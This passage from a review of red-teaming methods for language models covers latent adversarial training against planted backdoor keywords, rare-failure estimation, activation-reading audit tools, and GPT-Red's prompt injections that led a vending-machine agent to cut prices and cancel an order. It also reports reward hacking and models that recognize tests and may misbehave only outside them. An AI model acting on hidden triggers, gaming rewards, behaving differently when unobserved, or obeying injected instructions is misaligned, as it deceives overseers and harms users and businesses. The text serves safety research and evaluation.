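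The drawback, as Casper and colleagues point out, is that many hidden states can't result from any real input. Suppose two neurons both respond to French text and always have the same activation. Turning one on and the other off might make the model produce something harmful, but no prompt could produce that combination of activations. Casper and colleagues keep each altered activation within the range they observed on real inputs, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each of the two neurons would still have a normal value. A harmful answer under such a change is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that users could trigger the failure.

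This matters less for repairing a model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used the method to remove planted backdoors from five language models. The backdoors made the models give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. The training data used to remove them included general examples of harmful and harmless answers, but not the keywords.

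The experiment compared ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favor the harmless answer in each pair, with the same training under altered hidden states. A separate model scored the answers to prompts that contained the keyword, giving safer answers higher scores. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Keyword | Before training | Preference training | With altered hidden states |
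|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

On the fifth model, ordinary preference training made the backdoor stronger, while adding altered hidden states removed it. The method doesn't require finding the trigger or having a dictionary that contains it. A developer who mainly wants a safer model may benefit more from this method than from any coverage score.

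But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell from the training whether the model had a backdoor or whether it is gone. Sheshadri and colleagues could check only because they knew the keywords. Checking matters because the method sometimes backfires. In two experiments by Casper and colleagues with Llama 2 and the same planted triggers, latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than their baseline on one dataset and worse on the other. Some settings entrenched the backdoors.

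All the language models in both studies had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Researchers were still developing the method in 2026. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a way to make it more efficient, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements from personality tests.

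### Estimating failures too rare to find

If a search finds no failures, the developer may still want to know how likely one is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate this. Their stand-in for a failure was a specific next token that a small model predicts on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to be useful. They ran the model 4.3 billion times to get the true probabilities.

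One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the bias. Suppose the output occurs when, and only when, a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one ordinary input in a million. If the sampler puts the phrase in half its inputs, each hit gets a weight of 1/500,000. A sample of 100 inputs would have about 50 hits, so the estimate would be 50/500,000 divided by 100, or one in a million. Importance sampling requires finding inputs that produce the output, so Wu and Hilton treat it as a form of red-teaming.

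The other approach extrapolates from activations and doesn't need to find any such input. Wu and Hilton's best version records the activations just before the output and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

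Both approaches beat random sampling. At an equal budget, importance sampling, which searches for inputs, was generally more accurate than extrapolating from activations. The comparison measured the accuracy of estimates, not the number of failures found.

It also depended on help that a real tester wouldn't have. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, for which the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose an error measure that can handle zeros and a new method that approaches the rare output in stages:

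1. Start with a set of typical activations.
2. Keep those that come closest to producing the rare output.
3. Copy and vary them, using a statistical model of normal activations to keep them plausible.
4. Repeat until the remaining activations produce the output, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If one activation in ten survives each stage and the output appears after nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

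On similarly small models, the best method depended on how much worse it was to underestimate than to overestimate. When the two errors were about equally bad, the new method beat the earlier activation method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were much worse, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That bias may be useful in a safety audit, where the main worry is missing a catastrophic failure.

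For the fourth premise, a probability is more useful than a coverage percentage. A developer with a billion users can estimate how many failures to expect from a rate of one failure in a billion prompts, but not from "83 percent of features covered". Wu and Hilton suggest using such probability estimates to look for models that behave well only during training. The tester would choose an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in deployment.

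Planted triggers are a hard case for these methods, though. If none of the sampled inputs contains the trigger, their activations may carry no information about its effect. Treating parts of the activations as independent is also risky when the failure depends on one particular combination of them. Wu and Hilton give an example that favors extrapolation, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. The example doesn't carry over to deliberately planted backdoors, which don't behave randomly. The experiments covered only single-token outputs from models with one, two or four layers.

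### Reading activations during an audit

Auditors can try to find out what activations represent instead of measuring whether they are new. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model they are studying. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

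Researchers at Anthropic gave this tool to AI agents and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is more direct evidence of practical value than any coverage criterion has, because the agents had to explain what was wrong with the model. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, since the model was known to have a problem.

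The texts can be wrong. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this type, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Activations can also help with the third premise, recognizing misbehavior. A search may reach a bad state without anyone noticing if the answer looks fine. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. Such a probe could serve as a red team's oracle, but Wang and colleagues' results on harmful requests are a reason to check that the probe hasn't just learned typical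 wording.

### Models that recognize tests

Red-teaming relies on a model behaving in tests as it will in use. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains that this can fail because the model's behavior may depend on cues that distinguish a test from real use, such as formatting or the available tools, as well as on the prompt. Earlier work cited in the paper found that language models can tell tests from real use better than chance, even without explicit markers.

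If developers fix every failure they find, the remaining failures will tend to be those that occur only outside tests. Santos-Grueiro argues that better test coverage can shift misbehavior outside tests without eliminating it. A suite could cover every topic and every harm-related feature and still miss these failures if the model treats every prompt as a test.

Activations may offer a partial remedy. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although its answers didn't mention this.

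A coverage report could use this information to count recognized tests separately. Suppose a suite of 1,000 prompts covers 40 categories of harm, but the model's activations indicate that it recognizes 900 of the prompts as tests. If the other 100 prompts cover only 12 categories, the tester has much weaker evidence about the remaining 28. Separate counts would be more useful than a single percentage, but they require a reliable detector of test recognition.

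Santos-Grueiro also tried to train models so that a probe could no longer detect test cues in their hidden states. The training reduced misbehavior that depended on those cues. In models with a planted trigger, however, the misbehavior could disappear while the probe still detected the cue. Information about the test can therefore remain in the hidden states without affecting what the model does. Santos-Grueiro also derives an upper limit on how much behavior can differ between tests and deployment. The limit depends on how much information about the setting reaches the hidden states that drive decisions. It is a way to think about the fourth premise, but Santos-Grueiro says it is not a safety guarantee.

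### Red-teaming without activations

Activation-guided search competes with methods that use only a model's outputs, and these have become very strong. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages or emails. It has access to the target's responses and often its token probabilities, but not its activations.

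GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection challenge. It also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In a test on a real vending machine business run by an AI agent, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

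OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate against the new model on the challenge scenarios was below 4 percent. Researchers have yet to show a comparable practical result for coverage-guided testing of language models.

Search guided by outputs suits prompt injection because the attacker has a definite goal and can see whether an attempt worked. With a rare trigger, the outputs may show no progress until the search has found the whole trigger. We also can't tell from GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 which failures its attacks never approached. Information from activations could help most in these two cases.

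### No comparison at equal cost

No published study appears to compare activation-guided and behavior-guided red-teaming with equal resources. *ContextBench* comes closest, but its successful internal target required examples of the trigger. Wu and Hilton gave their methods the same resources but were estimating probabilities. The coverage-guided fuzzers for language models found more failures than random mutation did, but random mutation is a much weaker baseline than GPT-Red.

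A fair experiment could plant all three kinds of trigger in a set of models: some with their own feature, some that combine common features, and some missing from the feature dictionary. Three searches would then start from the same prompts and change them in the same ways. One would keep prompts that bring the output closer to misbehavior, another would keep prompts that produce new activations, and the third would keep prompts at random. The experiment would compare how many different triggers each search found.

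The compute budget would have to include reading the activations. If this doubled the compute needed for each prompt, the activation-guided search could try only half as many prompts, so it would have to find triggers more than twice as often per prompt to find more overall. Training the dictionary would count too, unless the testers could reuse it for many searches.
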